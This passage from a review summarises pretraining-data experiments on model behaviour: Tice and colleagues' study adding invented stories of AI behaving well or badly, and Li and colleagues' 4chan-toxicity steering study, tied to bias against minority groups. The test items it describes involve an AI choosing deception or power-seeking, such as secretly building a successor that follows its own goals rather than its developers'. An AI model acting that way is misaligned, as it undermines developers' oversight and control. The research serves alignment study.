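The largest controlled experiment on adding text concerns the portrayal of AI systems, not of minority groups. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI becomes more likely to act that way. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text without most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's.

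Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, such as building a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly follows the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any tuning. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
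|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect persisted after later training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. The safety examples in that tuning mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, while the questions concerned deception and seeking power, so tuning aimed at the same problem might have narrowed the gap further.

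Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, so Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and could not measure how much results vary by chance. Developers may not need to repeat the whole process, because adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining gave 15.2% after tuning, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The models with good examples scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

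The effects may be weaker for minority groups. The prompts told the model that it was an AI assistant, so the added documents described the character it was playing. Text about Muslims describes people the model writes about, and may affect its portrayals of them differently. Millions of invented stories about admirable Rohingya overcoming hardship would replace one narrow portrayal with another, much like the portrayal of "resilient" women in *Marked Personas*. Stories about Rohingya dentists with ordinary problems would be more useful.

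### Keeping toxic text on purpose

Tice and colleagues also found, oddly, that after tuning, the model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that many examples of bad behaviour in the training text may make that behaviour easier to train out of a model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea for toxic language. Models represent many concepts as directions in their activations, and they have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other:

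E(i) = max |v_i · v_j| over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with, say, slang, pushing activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts them 0.8 units along the direction for slang. In a tiny artificial model, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. A model trained on more toxic text should therefore have a more distinct direction for toxicity, so developers can push activations away from it with less damage.

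The main experiment kept the amount of C4 text fixed and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 1B on these mixtures, then had them continue prompts from a collection whose hostile examples target 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. A classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100:

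| Method after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but made every method work better. Strong steering damaged the model's predictions, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Medium steering gave a toxicity of 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, which was far less toxic than the C4 model under strong steering at a similar loss of 2.88. Beyond 10%, adding more 4chan text made steering less effective.

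This doesn't contradict Trhlik and colleagues, who reduced bias by deleting toxic sentences, because they tested models with no later treatment. It also fits Welbl and colleagues' finding that a classifier that detected toxicity from their model's activations became slightly less accurate after the strictest filtering.

It is doubtful whether the method would help with affective skew. The toxicity scores came from the same classifier that Welbl and colleagues used, which often marks harmless mentions of gay people as toxic. Part of the improvement could therefore come from models that avoid naming groups. The 4chan text came from a board called "Politically Incorrect" and presumably teaches hostile associations as well as insults. Steering against insults might leave those associations in politely worded stories, as seems to have happened when Trhlik and colleagues had toxic sentences rewritten.

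### Compared with tuning afterwards

In the two studies that combined changed training text with tuning, models trained on the changed text did better after tuning than models trained on unchanged text. Li and colleagues' 4chan text also made tuning more effective. DPO lowered toxicity by 22 points in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about 2.5 points in the model trained only on C4. Tice and colleagues' good examples did not make tuning more effective. Tuning slightly raised that model's rate of bad choices, but the rate stayed below that of the model trained on unchanged text because it had started much lower. Neither study measured how a model portrays a minority group, so we don't know whether the same holds for affective skew.

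Tuning is cheaper and quicker to correct than the training text. If a developer discovers after release that a model casts a character named Ahmed as the burglar, they can address it by tuning the existing model on new preference data, while a new filter or swap requires pretraining again. Filtering costs little for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. Swapping costs more because another model has to rewrite the collection. On present evidence, adding text late in pretraining is the best compromise, since it doesn't require starting over or removing anything true.

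The four signs that separate removal from masking give only a patchy comparison:

- **Names and dialect.** Swapping reduced bias on word association tests, which often use names instead of group labels. Filtering made continuations of African American English less toxic but made the dialect itself harder for the model to predict.
- **Ordinary tasks.** After fine-tuning for tasks such as judging film reviews, Qian and colleagues' models changed 4.25% of their answers when the text named a different group, compared with 4.75% for models without swapped pretraining text. The opioid test shows that choosing calmer sources can fail this test badly.
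- **Inside the model.** Adding 4chan text made toxicity easier to read from the activations. Nobody has checked whether swapping or adding text weakens the internal link between a group and violence.
- **Return after further training.** Tice and colleagues' improvement persisted when they trained the models further on harmless material, which is the best result of this kind, though it concerns AI systems. Keeping toxic text can't pass this test even in principle. The method preserves what the model learned and relies on later control, so if someone switches the steering off, the output is more toxic than if the developer had left the text out.
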